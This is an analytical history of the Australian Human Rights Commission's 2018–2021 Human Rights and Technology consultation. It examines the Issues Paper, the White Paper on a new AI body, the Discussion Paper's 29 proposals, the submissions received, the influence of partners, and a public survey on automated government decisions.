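# How the Australian Human Rights Commission consulted on human rights and technology, 2018–2021

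## Setting up the project: mandate, partners and launch

The Australian Human Rights Commission ran the Human Rights and Technology Project between 2018 and 2021. It was a national inquiry, led by Human Rights Commissioner Edward Santow, into how Australia should protect people's rights as governments and companies took up artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies. The Commission consulted the public in two rounds. For the first, it published an Issues Paper in July 2018 with background and open questions, followed in January 2019 by a White Paper, written with the World Economic Forum, on whether Australia needed a lead organisation for AI. The second round began in December 2019 with a Discussion Paper containing 29 draft proposals. The Final Report, dated 1 March 2021 and released that May, made 38 recommendations.

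### The Commission and its powers

Federal Parliament set up the Commission in 1986 as an independent statutory body. The Commission was to administer an Australian Bill of Rights that was before Parliament at the same time, but the bill never became law. The Commission recounts this history in its 2019 paper *Free and Equal* and concedes that the bill's failure left a gap in its work. Australia has signed seven core human rights treaties, but by the Commission's account it is the only common law system with neither a constitutional bill of rights nor a national human rights Act. People who complain of unlawful discrimination can go to court if conciliation fails, but for other human rights breaches they cannot, and the most the Commission can do is report the breach to the Attorney-General.

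*Human Rights and Technology Final Report* (Farthing, Howell and colleagues, 2021) includes a letter in which Santow told the Attorney-General that the Commission had conducted its technology inquiry under section 11 of the *Australian Human Rights Commission Act 1986* (AustLII, 1986). Under that section, the Commission may promote public discussion of human rights, run research and education programs, and inquire into practices that may be contrary to human rights. It may also report to the Minister, "on its own initiative or when requested by the Minister", on laws that Parliament should make or action that the Commonwealth should take.

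Because the Commission could act "on its own initiative", it did not have to wait for a minister to order an inquiry and set its terms. It could choose the subject, the questions and its partners. But its 38 recommendations were not legally binding, so a government could adopt or ignore them. The Commission had to rely on persuasion, which helps to explain why it sought allies in government, business and universities before it consulted the public.

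The Act also bars the Commission from inquiring into the acts or practices of intelligence agencies, some of which are heavy users of surveillance technology. The Commission must pass complaints about these agencies to the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security. The bar does not cover its power to report on what the law should be.

### A human rights approach, and one central term

In the Issues Paper, the Australian Human Rights Commission took the position that the world needed no new human rights for the digital age. The task was to apply the existing ones, such as privacy and equal treatment, to new technologies. Farthing and colleagues set out the method under the acronym PANEL:

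- **Participation:** the people whom a technology affects take part in decisions about it, along with experts and decision makers.
- **Accountability:** someone monitors whether governments and companies meet human rights standards, and there is a way to enforce them.
- **Non-discrimination and equality:** the principles of anti-discrimination law apply, with particular thought for vulnerable people.
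- **Empowerment:** the community understands what a technology does to people's lives and can seek a review or a remedy.
- **Legality:** the law recognises rights as enforceable.

This approach differs on enforcement from the ethics codes that governments and companies were then writing for AI. Farthing and colleagues accept that an ethical framework can complement enforceable rights, but deny that it can replace them. The first principle, participation, is also a fair standard for judging the Commission's own consultation.

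The inquiry came to focus on access to digital communication technologies for people with disability and on "AI-informed decision making". A decision counted as AI-informed if AI was a material factor in it and it had a legal or similarly significant effect for an individual. The Commission took the wording of the second condition from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. A bank's refusal of a home loan would meet both conditions if a model's score was a material factor, even if a bank officer made the final decision. The second condition excluded many everyday uses of AI, such as film recommendations, and kept the inquiry on decisions that people might want to challenge.

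### How the project began

Santow, a lawyer, joined the Public Interest Advocacy Centre (PIAC), a legal charity in Sydney, in 2010 and became its chief executive. Attorney-General George Brandis announced his five-year appointment in May 2016, according to the NSW Bar Association's *Appointments to the Human Rights Commission* (2016). In a statement published by PIAC, Santow spoke of combating inequality and making human rights "real and meaningful", but did not mention technology. Technology became one part of his portfolio, which also covered refugees, counter-terrorism and freedom of expression.

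The Commission announced the project in February 2018. According to iTnews' *Australian project to embed human rights in new technology*, it aimed to find ways to prioritise human rights in the design and regulation of new technologies, and planned a conference and an issues paper for the middle of the year. Santow gave his reasons for the project shortly before the launch, in Pro Bono Australia's *Major Sydney Event Explores Human Rights And Technology* (2018). He said that AI had produced thought-controlled wheelchairs, but that big data threatened privacy and democratic systems, and that "too often we are playing catch up with our human rights".

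The federal government had already begun related work. Its May 2018 budget set aside almost $30 million for a technology roadmap, a standards framework and a national AI ethics framework. The Department of Industry was preparing a Digital Economy Strategy, and the competition regulator had been investigating digital platforms and their effect on Australian journalism since December 2017. In the Issues Paper, the Commission promised to build on this work and avoid duplicating it. None of these three initiatives started from human rights law, which was the best argument for a separate inquiry. But the ethics framework covered much of the same ground and was already funded, so the Commission risked reporting after ministers had settled on voluntary principles.

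### The launch in Sydney

The Commission launched the project and the Issues Paper on 24 July 2018 at a one-day conference at Sydney's Four Seasons Hotel. *Technology and Human Rights* (2018), an article from the Commonwealth Forum of National Human Rights Institutions (CFNHRI), puts attendance at about 450. The speakers included Steve Crown, a vice-president of Microsoft; Kathy Baxter of the software company Salesforce; Aza Raskin, co-founder of the US-based Center for Humane Technology; Joseph Cannataci, the UN Special Rapporteur on the right to privacy; and Alan Finkel, Australia's Chief Scientist.

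Santow told them that they were living through a revolution in which people were both the beneficiaries and "the ones facing the guillotine", as CIO's *Human Rights Commission* reported. He rejected holding technology back, arguing that anyone who tried would fail like King Canute before the tide and would also lose the benefits of AI. He proposed instead to understand the risks to basic rights and build a framework, legal and otherwise, to deal with them. Santow, who led the inquiry, was therefore already committed to regulated adoption when it opened, and people who wanted some technologies kept out altogether had to argue against that position.

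Finkel (2018), in *What kind of society do we want to be*, proposed a more specific scheme in which an expert body would write standards for ethical technology together with consumer groups and industry. A company could then submit a product and its internal processes to an independent auditor and, if it passed, display a mark he called the Turing Certificate, modelled on the Fairtrade stamp. He meant this voluntary system only for low-risk consumer goods such as phone apps. For government, he favoured the "Golden Rule" of Michael Pezzullo, the secretary of Home Affairs, under which no AI system should take away a person's right or entitlement unless the decision can ultimately be traced to an accountable human. Finkel warned against expecting a single AI law to do everything. Australia had handled IVF with a mix of laws, industry codes and social norms that changed with the science, and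 he expected AI to need the same.

CIO reported criticism that civil liberties and privacy groups had too small a place among the speakers, and counted only one from that camp, Brett Solomon of the digital rights organisation Access Now. The day before, Digital Rights Watch's *Urgent reform of digital rights frameworks required, warn online human rights experts* (2018) had warned that Australians' rights would erode without a radical rethink of government policy, but the group had no speaker by CIO's count. The complaint has some force, since Microsoft, Google and Salesforce all had speakers and their products were part of the subject. But the speakers also included Cannataci, who held the UN's privacy post, and Emma Bennison of Blind Citizens Australia, who described how an app that connects her to a remote assistant had let her find a café and order from the menu. Solomon also brought a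 paper, Access Now's *In Australia, an inflection point for human rights*, which covered encryption, government surveillance and three other issues. The conference gave the companies an early hearing, but it was only an opening event, and groups with little presence there could still make submissions.

### Who paid and who advised

The project had four major partners: the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills, the legal publisher LexisNexis and the University of Technology Sydney (UTS). Farthing and colleagues write that the partners contributed expertise and "some financial and in-kind resources", but give no figure. Herbert Smith Freehills designed and printed the Issues Paper, according to the acknowledgments in the copy filed with *Human Rights and Technology*, Svantesson's 2018 submission from Bond University. The firm also lent the Commission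 a member of staff. The Digital Transformation Agency, the research body Data61 and the World Economic Forum gave further support, and the technology company Cisco sponsored the conference.

The Commission also appointed an Expert Reference Group, whose members worked without pay. They met quarterly, reviewed drafts, and advised on strategy, the consultation process and the recommendations. The group had twelve members in July 2018.

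| Member | Post in July 2018 | Tie to a partner, supporter or sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Amanda Alford | Director of policy and advocacy, National Association of Community Legal Centres | – |
| Margaret Beazley | President, NSW Court of Appeal | – |
| Genevieve Bell | Professor, Australian National University; senior fellow, Intel | – |
| Peter Dunne | Partner, Herbert Smith Freehills | Major partner |
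| Tobias Feakin | Australian Ambassador for Cyber Affairs | Major partner (Foreign Affairs and Trade) |
| Alan Finkel | Chief Scientist of Australia | – |
| Verity Firth | Executive director, social justice, UTS | Major partner |
| Peter Leonard | Principal, Data Synergies | – |
| Brooke Massender | Head of pro bono, Herbert Smith Freehills | Major partner |
| Sean Murphy | Accessibility software engineer, Cisco | Conference sponsor |
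| Myfanwy Wallwork | Executive director, emerging markets, LexisNexis | Major partner |
| Toby Walsh | Professor of AI, University of New South Wales; Data61 | Supporter |

All four major partners had staff on the panel, making up five of its twelve members. Walsh and Murphy also worked for organisations backing the project in some way, which brought the total to seven.

Santow later said, in UTS's *Human rights and artificial intelligence*, that the Commission knew human rights well but "lacked the deep technical expertise in new technology and AI". The partnership helped fill this gap by bringing in specialists on problems such as algorithmic bias. It also provided workshops where officials, companies, academics and civil society could meet. The Chief Scientist and a senior judge read the drafts, which helped because the Commission can only make recommendations.

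The risk lay in the overlap of roles. UTS provided resources, had a seat on the panel, commented on drafts and also made its own submission. LexisNexis had stated the kind of outcome it preferred before the consultation opened. In a statement of 4 June 2018, its general manager, Simon Wilkins, said the company wanted to help create "a governance model with the mandate to monitor responsible innovation" (LexisNexis 2018). The Commission took up the idea of a lead body for AI in the White Paper seven months later. There is no evidence that the company caused this, and the idea was widely discussed. Some of the independent advisers had views too. In the week of the launch, Walsh told InnovationAus that government had to regulate more and could not "just let the tech companies play". Experts usually have opinions, and his ran against the interests of the large technology firms.

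The Commission answered such concerns in one sentence, printed in the Issues Paper and repeated when it released the Final Report, which said it was "solely responsible" for all material the project produced. This makes clear who is accountable for the text, but not how far a partner shaped a draft or what an adviser should do when a proposal affects the adviser's own employer. To its credit, the Commission published the names of the partners and advisers from the start, so anyone could compile the table above.

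The panel's membership also bears on the principle of participation. The day after the launch, CIO's report on the conference described a New South Wales police program that uses data to pick out likely offenders. It said an Aboriginal child under 15 was almost 31 times more likely to be singled out than a white child. Farthing and colleagues themselves warn that facial recognition makes more errors with some racial groups. Yet no member of the panel held a post at an organisation representing Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people or any other racial minority, and none came from a disability or civil liberties organisation. Alford's community legal centres and Murphy's work on accessibility came closest. Roundtables and submissions could fill some of this gap, but they let people comment, whereas the panel helped decide how the consultation would run.

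### The timetable

The Commission planned three documents in July 2018 and produced four.

| Document | Planned in July 2018 | Actual date |
|---|---|---|
| Issues Paper | July 2018 | 24 July 2018 |
| White Paper | Not in the plan | January 2019 |
| Discussion Paper | Early 2019 | December 2019 |
| Final Report | By early 2020 | Dated 1 March 2021, released May 2021 |

The timetable was unsettled from the start. LexisNexis and Pro Bono Australia had both said the Final Report was due in late 2019, and on launch day iTnews' *Push to insert human rights into emerging tech* called the inquiry a two-year project while Finkel spoke of three years. COVID-19 overlapped with the last phase but cannot explain the first delay, because the Discussion Paper was already most of a year late when it appeared in December 2019.

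The delay left Santow little time in office to press ministers to act on the report. The Commission had tentatively planned to publish its conclusions and carry them out in 2019–2020, and a report in early 2020 would have given him more than a year. He stepped down on 28 July 2021, about two months after the report's release.

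## The first round: open questions and the idea of a lead body for AI

The Issues Paper was about 50 pages long and contained ten questions for the public. People had ten weeks, until 2 October 2018, to reply in writing, and the Commission promised roundtables in the second half of the year. Submissions could be formal or informal, and people could answer only the questions they chose. The Commission planned to publish the replies online but would keep them confidential on request. These rules made it easy for anyone willing to write to take part, but the paper itself, with more than 200 endnotes, suited lawyers and officials better than people whose loan or benefit an algorithm might decide.

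### Ten questions

The Australian Human Rights Commission began by asking which technologies raise particular human rights concerns, and how they affect groups such as children, older people, women, LGBTI people and Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples. It gave some examples that a general debate about technology could easily miss. For example, Facebook "memorialises" the page of a user who has died and may keep displaying photographs of that person, although the laws and customs of some Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples forbid this.

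Questions 3 and 4 dealt with regulation. The Commission asked what gaps Australian law had, what principles should guide new rules, what Australia could learn from other countries, and what government and business should do beyond legislation. It described three types of rule. Bright-line rules are simple but can be too rigid or too narrow. Principles adapt to new circumstances, but people may dispute what they require. Detailed rules give certainty but leave loopholes. The Commission suggested that principles might suit technology because it changes so fast.

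The next three questions concerned AI-informed decisions. To show why checks should come before a system goes into use, the Commission imagined a judge, Justice X, who sentences young people more harshly than adults. Appeals could correct each sentence, but removing the judge would be better, and never appointing such a person would be better still. Similarly, a biased lending system may refuse many people before anyone has enough decisions to see the pattern. The Commission described one remedy, an "algorithmic impact assessment", in which a public agency examines its own system, outside researchers review the work, and the people affected can challenge the result. Question 7 asked what role, "if any", there was for self-regulation, for regulation by design, or for an organisation leading on responsible innovation.

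The last three questions were about people with disability. The Commission asked what helped or hindered their access to technology, how law and policy should change, and how to encourage companies to adopt universal design, which means making products that as many people as possible can use without special adaptation. It pointed to touchscreens that blind people struggle to use, and to accessibility features that companies add only after launch, sometimes at extra cost.

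The Commission said the first round would help it decide which issues to concentrate on, but it had already partly decided. Six of the ten questions were about AI-informed decisions or accessible technology, and each of those subjects had its own chapter. Election manipulation, autonomous weapons and job losses got only brief mentions.

### What the first submissions asked for

The Commission numbered one of the replies 103, which gives a rough idea of how many it received. NSW Young Lawyers' *Human Rights and Technology Issues Paper* (2018), written by the technology law committee of a body for new lawyers and law students, asked for general legal rights. The committee thought regulating only particular technologies or sectors would be ineffective, since the technology would soon change while the rights stayed the same. It wanted a national human rights act or bill of rights, and a statutory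 right to sue for serious invasions of privacy, which the Australian Law Reform Commission had also recommended.

NSW Young Lawyers were most specific about what should happen after harm occurs. A person harmed by a complex system may face a long and costly dispute over whether the developer, the owner or the user is responsible. The committee proposed compensating the person quickly, through compulsory insurance or a compensation fund, and settling the blame afterwards. It also wanted the law to override secrecy clauses in settlements where other people had probably suffered the same harm without knowing it. Finally, it wanted an independent body to review the rules regularly to keep them current, and to investigate concerns from the community.

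The committee also criticised the questions, pointing out that the Issues Paper did not mention the right to decent work even though technology could make whole sets of skills redundant. It asked that employers consult workers and unions before major changes.

UTS's reply, *Human Rights and Technology Issues Paper*, drew on more than thirty of the university's researchers. They accepted the human rights approach but thought that it can miss gradual social effects and interests that are not strictly rights, and that it concentrates on preventing harm at the expense of considering what kind of future people want. For example, a court that receives increasingly accurate predictions of who will offend will feel bound to act on them. Even if no single decision breaches anyone's rights, over the years society will have traded some liberty for safety without debating it.

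The researchers also described a timing problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, regulators can still change its course but do not know its effects. By the time they know them, people and businesses depend on the technology and change is hard. UTS suggested releasing some technologies to a small part of the population first, under ethical oversight, and loosening or tightening the rules as evidence came in.

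UTS mainly recommended a Technology Assessment Office, which would study new technologies and their combined effects, certify some of them, educate the public, work with other regulators and advise government. It cited 17 such institutions set up in Europe since the 1970s, as well as the American one, which closed in 1995 after critics in Congress accused it of duplicating other work. The American case shows the weakness of an office that depends on politicians valuing its advice. UTS's summary called the proposed office a "regulatory body" at one point and an "advisory body" at another. The detailed plan fits "advisory body" better, since government would decide which advice to accept, and the listed functions include no power to fine anyone or compel evidence.

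UTS called itself the project's "only academic partner", and Verity Firth, its member of the Expert Reference Group, helped lead the submission. The university gave the Commission a draft before a joint roundtable, then used the discussion to decide what the final version needed. The public instructions for submissions offered no such exchange. Universities also stood to gain work from an office that commissions research. These ties do not make the arguments wrong, and UTS showed some independence by listing the limits of the Commission's own method. But the submission is better read as advice from within the project than as a sign of what the public wanted.

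### The White Paper's hypothesis

In January 2019 the Commission followed up the idea of a lead organisation in the White Paper, Davis, Farthing and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Santow co-wrote it with Nicholas Davis, the World Economic Forum's head of society and innovation, and others. The White Paper was not in the original timetable, but the Commission had announced it elsewhere in the Issues Paper, so it had decided to treat this idea separately before it received any submissions.

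Davis and colleagues began with the hypothesis that Australia needed to match the growth of innovation in AI with innovation in governing it. They reasoned that AI would drive economic growth, and that Australian companies were slow to invest in it. But AI could also discriminate, invade privacy and make decisions that nobody could explain. If these harms went unchecked, the public would lose trust in AI, which would stall its adoption and its benefits. Better governance would therefore serve both human rights and the economy.

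The evidence for these steps varied in quality. As an example of harm, the paper cited "robodebt", the automated scheme for recovering welfare payments, where the pursuit of efficiency had led to unjust outcomes and a loss of trust. The economic case relied on consultants' forecasts, and the claim that AI would add 40 per cent to world GDP by 2030 came from a university institute's brochure. The paper also quoted the heads of Facebook, Apple and other companies accepting that some regulation was coming, but such remarks commit a company to very little, least of all to a particular regulator.

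It was harder to argue for a single organisation than for better governance. Davis and colleagues conceded that Australia could govern AI in several ways, and that an existing body might take the lead, but they devoted most of the paper to one option, which they named the Responsible Innovation Organisation. They suggested a wide range of powers it could have, without endorsing a particular design.

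| Possible power | Model cited in the White Paper |
|---|---|
| Compel organisations to provide information, documents and evidence | The competition regulator |
| Set standards or codes, monitor compliance and fine offenders | The Privacy Commissioner, who can ask a federal court for a penalty; Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, which can impose fines itself |
| Certify AI products that meet human rights standards | The Chief Scientist's proposed certificate |
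| Decide complaints about AI-informed decisions and order remedies | None |
| Advise government on law, data and the purchase of AI systems | None |
| Test data sets for bias and publish codes of ethics | For the codes, existing standards such as those of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers |

A body with the first two powers could investigate a bank without its consent, while one with only the last two would resemble a research institute. Anyone who supported "a Responsible Innovation Organisation" might have meant either, so the Commission would have learned little from counting supporters.

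The White Paper nevertheless relied on such support. It said that submissions to the Issues Paper had "consistently expressed support for the concept of a new type of regulatory body", but the only supporter it named was UTS. Firth, who was from UTS, was among the advisers thanked for reviewing the White Paper. The office UTS had designed would mostly give advice. The other submissions cited nearby made different points. The Consumer Policy Research Centre was among those that wanted a response across the whole of government, because the problem fell between ministers' portfolios. The legal scholar Nicolas Suzor and four co-authors discussed self-regulation and co-regulation alongside enforceable sanctions. Both positions are compatible with a new body, but neither is a request for one. NSW Young Lawyers came closer by proposing an independent reviewer, though they mainly wanted new rights.

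Davis and colleagues had better support outside the submissions. In December 2018 the competition regulator had provisionally recommended that an authority monitor the algorithms of large digital platforms and an ombudsman hear complaints. Britain had set up a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Both showed that other governments and regulators took the idea of new institutions seriously, though the competition regulator's proposal covered only platforms.

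### Did the hypothesis steer the answers?

The White Paper's six questions divide into 13 parts. Three cover the goals of AI regulation, the bodies already active in the field and the gaps between them. The other ten concern the Responsible Innovation Organisation. Only one of the ten, on whether the organisation would have significant economic or social value, can be answered with a no. Two others cover the circumstances in which it would add value to the respondent's own organisation and how to measure the business case. The remaining seven assume that the organisation exists, and cover its aims, powers, structure, expertise, relations with other bodies, funding and evaluation. A sceptic could have argued under the earlier questions that existing regulators were enough, but would then have had nothing to say in response to most of the others.

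Such questions are useful for designing an institution but much less useful for finding out whether people want one. Davis and colleagues proposed to use the answers for both purposes, and said they might draw up a blueprint if the consultation showed "strong support". They did not say how much support would count as strong, or what they would do if respondents preferred to strengthen existing regulators. The question in the Issues Paper was a fairer test of whether people wanted a new institution because it included the words "if any".

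The deadline was 8 March 2019. Braneshop's *Australian Human Rights Commission AI* (2019), a post by an AI business dated 14 March, gave it as 18 March, which suggests an extension. The most direct challenge came from *Does AI Need Governance?*, an interim submission by Lindsay, Clarke and Greenleaf (2019). They wanted a new body because Australia had no policy organisation with lasting expertise in AI that was free of a possible duty to promote industry. But they called the proposed name "completely inappropriate". They argued that an organisation for "responsible innovation" would end up promoting innovation, and that its economic role would dominate and distort its views. They said regulation and economic stimulus might both be legitimate, but one organisation should not do both.

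This objection concerned the White Paper's central proposal. Davis and colleagues had suggested that the organisation could help businesses adopt AI while ensuring that their systems respected human rights, and they expected its business case to depend on faster adoption. They would argue that public trust makes the two aims compatible. That is plausible in the long run, but a regulator often has to choose between them in the short run. For example, if a profitable system turns out to discriminate and its owner asks for time to fix it, an official whose success depends on adoption has a reason to agree.

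Lindsay and colleagues designed their alternative to avoid that pressure. It would be a stand-alone body with a limited life, one full-time commissioner and several part-time ones. Its main work would be to help Australians shape standards and ethics for AI, and it would report to Parliament each year. They preferred public money because industry funding risked letting the industry capture the body. They also rejected the request for a measurable business case, saying strict econometric measures were neither possible nor desirable. Parliament could still pass laws against the most harmful uses of AI, but this body would not enforce them.

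The first author appears to be the David Lindsay who co-led the UTS submission, so the two replies may not be fully independent. Both support a new, mainly advisory body, so neither clearly backs the fines and compulsory powers in the White Paper.

The Allens Hub, a technology law centre at the University of New South Wales, described its reply in *Hub Submission* (2019) as setting out "views and concerns" about the regulation of AI, and stressed the need to focus on human rights and the risks to individuals. The reply, *Response to ‘Artificial Intelligence’* (2019), considered "if and how" the law should regulate such systems and tried to clarify the proposed organisation's structure and functions. The Hub answered only the questions on which it had relevant research.

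The *Submission to Australian Human Rights Commission and World Economic Forum* from the University of Queensland's Centre for Policy Futures put more weight on what the law should do for people, including giving them a right to an explanation, an appeal, a correction and redress. It also argued that free-market societies should accept some limits on free speech, just as they accept rules on food labels and tobacco advertising.

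Walter, Kemka and colleagues, from Braneshop, the firm Northraine and elsewhere, took almost the opposite emphasis from Lindsay and colleagues. Their joint reply, *Australian Human Rights Commission and World Economic Forum Project Submission*, listed innovation first among the goals of regulation, ahead of equity, competition and reducing harm. They hoped that government and industry would together write laws favouring AI systems that create jobs instead of replacing them.

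These replies suggest that the White Paper influenced which topics respondents discussed more than the opinions they gave. Lindsay and colleagues worked through the questions in order but rejected the organisation's name, its mixed purpose and the way of valuing it. However, the White Paper's framing discouraged comparison, because respondents did not have to say whether a bill of rights, a right to appeal or more money for the Privacy Commissioner would protect people better than a new organisation. The Commission needed to know that before it recommended one. The idea later became the proposal for an AI Safety Commissioner.

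### Two subjects remain

After the first round, the Commission narrowed the inquiry to AI-informed decisions and accessible technology, leaving aside social media and democracy, autonomous weapons and the future of work. The Issues Paper had explained that focusing on a limited number of issues would allow the Commission to make practical recommendations based on in-depth research. The Commission expected to identify other matters that deserved investigation later.

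That is a good reason to narrow an inquiry, but it does not explain why the Commission chose these two subjects. They did suit the Commission, which already handled discrimination complaints. Work on social media would have overlapped with the competition regulator's inquiry, and the Commission had little influence over weapons. The future of work was harder to exclude on such grounds, since Davis and colleagues had themselves listed radical changes in work among AI's likely effects.

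The choice also favoured one group over others. Part of the inquiry was still devoted to people with disability. The Commission had named children, older people and Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples in its second question, but the inquiry now covered them mainly where an AI-informed decision affected them. The same was true of workers. The inquiry covered a supermarket's use of AI to choose which cashiers to dismiss, but not the job losses if the supermarket replaced all of them with cameras and sensors. NSW Young Lawyers feared this kind of replacement and cited Amazon's shop without checkouts.

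## The second round: draft proposals, submissions, a survey and a technical study

After asking in the first round what the problems were, the Commission used the second to propose solutions and ask people to criticise them. It published the Discussion Paper in mid-December 2019, a month after the federal government conceded in court that its robodebt scheme had unlawfully demanded money from people who owed nothing. According to Global Government Forum's *Australia sets out proposals to protect public from dangers of emerging tech* (2019), the Commission described the 232-page document as "written in pencil rather than ink".

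In a summary of its *Discussion Paper* (2019), the Australian Human Rights Commission reported that AI had drawn the strongest community response so far. This was partly because the Commission had devoted its whole White Paper to AI. People had also repeatedly said they were starting to realise that their personal information could be used against them. The Commission drew three goals from the first round: AI should comply with human rights law, do as little harm as possible, and be used accountably.

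### Twenty-nine drafts and nine questions

The Discussion Paper had four parts, and most of the proposals were about AI.

| Part | Subject | Proposals | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Introduction and framework | 1–2 | None |
| B | Artificial intelligence | 3–18 | A–F |
| C | National leadership on AI | 19 | None |
| D | Accessible technology | 20–29 | G–I |

The Commission proposed a national strategy on new technologies and an inquiry into ethical frameworks. It wanted laws requiring that people be told when AI had played a material part in a significant decision about them. The laws would also preserve people's right to an explanation, let them sue over serious invasions of privacy, and create a presumption that whoever deployed a system was liable for it. The Commission also wanted a moratorium on using facial recognition in significant decisions until better laws were in place.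 Its other proposals included a tool for human rights impact assessments, purchasing rules for government, a "regulatory sandbox" (a controlled setting for testing systems), and an AI Safety Commissioner to provide national leadership. For people with disability, it proposed accessible government technology, more captioning and audio description, work on cheaper broadband, training for designers and a new standard under disability discrimination law.

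The nine lettered questions covered matters the Commission had not settled. For example, the Commission asked whether its definition of AI-informed decision making was suitable for use in regulation, and whether the law should presume a decision unlawful if nobody could reasonably explain it. The question about the sandbox had eight parts.

The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Human Rights and Technology Project Discussion Paper Submission Form* reproduced every proposal and question, with a space for a reply under each. People could respond to as many or as few as they liked. The form was optional, and it had no space for comments on issues the Commission had not raised.

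The main advantage of asking about drafts is that the answers are more precise. When the Commission asked in the Issues Paper what gaps the law had, one person could propose a bill of rights and another a technology office, and the Commission could not easily compare the two. With a draft, people can dispute a single phrase, which is the sort of comment a legislator would need. For example, Suzor, Burdon and colleagues (2020), in *DMRC Submission to Human Rights and Technology Discussion Paper*, supported the definition of AI-informed decision making and liked the phrase "materially assisted", but wanted to know which uses of AI by private companies would have a "significant effect".

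The disadvantage is that the drafts determined what people discussed, so anyone who preferred a different measure had to raise it themselves. It was also hard to tell whether someone who skipped a proposal agreed with it, did not care about it or did not understand it. The form used the term "rebuttable presumption" without explaining that it means something a court assumes until someone proves otherwise. Many of the people whose benefits or loans were at stake would not know this.

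People still raised concerns beyond the draft proposals. PIAC's *Australian Human Rights Commission Human Rights and Technology Discussion Paper* (2020) warned about the effect of AI-informed decisions on people sleeping rough, a group that none of the 29 proposals mentions.

The Discussion Paper was also fairer than the White Paper on whether Australia needed a new body for AI, because a sceptic could now answer "no" to Proposal 19. But the Commission still did not ask people to compare an AI Safety Commissioner with giving the same money to existing regulators.

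### Late submissions and a pandemic

SBS's *Why Australia's peak human rights body is worried about artificial intelligence* gave the deadline for submissions as 10 March 2020. People had 12 weeks to respond, two more than for the Issues Paper, but these included Christmas and the summer holidays.

Many submissions carry later dates. Crawford's *Submission to the Australian Human Rights Commission* (2020), written for New York University's AI Now Institute, is dated 13 March. PIAC's submission is dated 7 April. Suzor and colleagues dated theirs 14 April, as did the Australian Council of Learned Academies (ACOLA) with its *Australian Human Rights Commission Consultation on Human Rights and Technology Discussion Paper* (2020).

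The Commission numbered these four submissions 51, 68, 80 and 83, in date order. If it numbered submissions as they arrived, about half of the 108 came in after the original deadline. So many late submissions, and the shared date of 14 April, the day after the Easter break, suggest that the Commission had set a new deadline, though it is unclear whether it formally did so. COVID-19 is the likely reason for the delay, since the World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March, the day after submissions were due. Accepting late submissions was sensible, because a strict deadline would have favoured organisations that the pandemic had not disrupted.

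The Law Council of Australia's *Human rights and technology* (2020) called the consultation "particularly prescient" because social distancing had made people more dependent on technology. Social distancing also made consultation harder, because the Commission had relied on roundtables and interviews as well as written submissions, and people could no longer easily meet. Farthing and colleagues point out that inaccessible technology becomes a bigger problem for people with disability when everyone has to work and communicate from a distance. This problem also affected the Commission's consultation, which needed to hear from people with disability.

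One session from this period was for investors. RIAA's *Consultation on Human Rights and Technology*, a notice from the Responsible Investment Association Australasia, invited its members to a presentation on 4 May and a discussion with Santow, presumably online, on 12 May. Each organisation could send two people, and the association suggested those in charge of data, risk or human resources. Investors were worth consulting because they can put pressure on the companies they own. The discussion lasted an hour and covered five broad topics, from regulation to accessibility. That left about two minutes for each of the 29 proposals, enough to hear general reactions but not to examine their wording.

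Written submissions came from a wide range of people and organisations. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Telstra and the Commonwealth Bank replied, as did two unions, Blind Citizens Australia, Vision Australia and several legal aid and consumer groups. Two of the project's major partners, Herbert Smith Freehills and UTS, also made submissions. Of the submitters the Commission named, only the Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Legal Service in Queensland was clearly an organisation for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people.

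### What submitters said about the exercise

Suzor and colleagues, from the Queensland University of Technology, thanked the Commission for "an engaged process over a sustained period" and broadly agreed with its proposals. Suzor had also co-written a reply to the Issues Paper. But the group had some interest in the success of the process, because the Commission had proposed in Proposal 9 that a new national research centre, which included their own centre, should prioritise work on explaining AI-informed decisions.

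Five civil liberties groups were less satisfied. In a joint submission, Liberty Victoria's *Human Rights and Technology Discussion Paper*, they listed three recommendations from their earlier replies that they said the Commission had not addressed. They wanted it to:

- acknowledge that making and disposing of technology has environmental and social consequences in other countries;
- deal with Indigenous data sovereignty, meaning the control of Indigenous peoples over data about them, and with the continuing effects of colonial history on how Australia uses technology;
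- add protections where governments or others aim new technology at vulnerable groups or use it in criminal justice.

The point about Indigenous peoples is hard to dismiss. The Issues Paper had asked about Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples, but none of the 29 proposals and nine questions mentions them. The groups gave specific examples, including a police program that targets suspects, a cashless welfare card and the surveillance base at Pine Gap. The legal bar on inquiring into intelligence agencies may explain why the Commission avoided Pine Gap, but it did not apply to policing or welfare.

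The other two complaints are weaker. The environmental effects of technology were well outside the two subjects the Commission had chosen. As for vulnerable groups, the Commission had proposed that government consult the people most likely to be affected before it used an AI system, and its moratorium would have covered some police uses of facial recognition. The groups wanted a more systematic approach, with stricter rules for high-risk uses, as the European Union was considering.

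Farthing and colleagues answered complaints of this kind only in general terms. They accepted that new technologies raised many other pressing issues, said that the project had focused on two areas, and referred readers to the Discussion Paper's summary of the others. They explained the inquiry's limits but not why the groups' particular points fell outside them.

The Allens Hub's *Submission* recommended treating the human rights work as part of a broader law reform project and learning from past projects, particularly about how to engage the public. The Hub also wanted the Commission to define the scope of reform with clearer terms than "artificial intelligence", and to consider restrictions in the context of each use.

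Farthing and colleagues, writing for the Commission, agreed that the term "AI" was vague but said that no ready alternative was widely understood. They promised to name the specific technology or technique where practical. They also quoted a definition that some submitters had favoured, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development.

That is a reasonable answer for a public report, but it would not be enough for a statute. Robodebt, for example, used simple arithmetic to calculate debts, assuming that people's earnings had stayed steady through the year. A law that covered only sophisticated AI could miss the scandal that Santow used to argue for new rules. The Commission tried to avoid this by including "some forms of automation" in its use of the term, but the word "some" left open which ones.

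### The national survey

To hear from people who might not know about the inquiry or have time to write a submission, the Commission hired the polling company Essential Research to survey the public. Farthing and colleagues cite the company's report of 29 July 2020 and give the sample as 1,058 Australian adults. The Commission's questions were probably part of *The Essential Report* (2020), the company's fortnightly online poll, which also had 1,058 respondents, who answered between 23 and 26 July.

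The results below come from Farthing and colleagues and from Technology Decisions' *Australians call for accountable AI* (2020).

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Did not know that government uses AI to make important decisions about people | 46% |
| Wanted to know when a government decision was automated | 85% |
| Wanted reasons for the decision | 88% |
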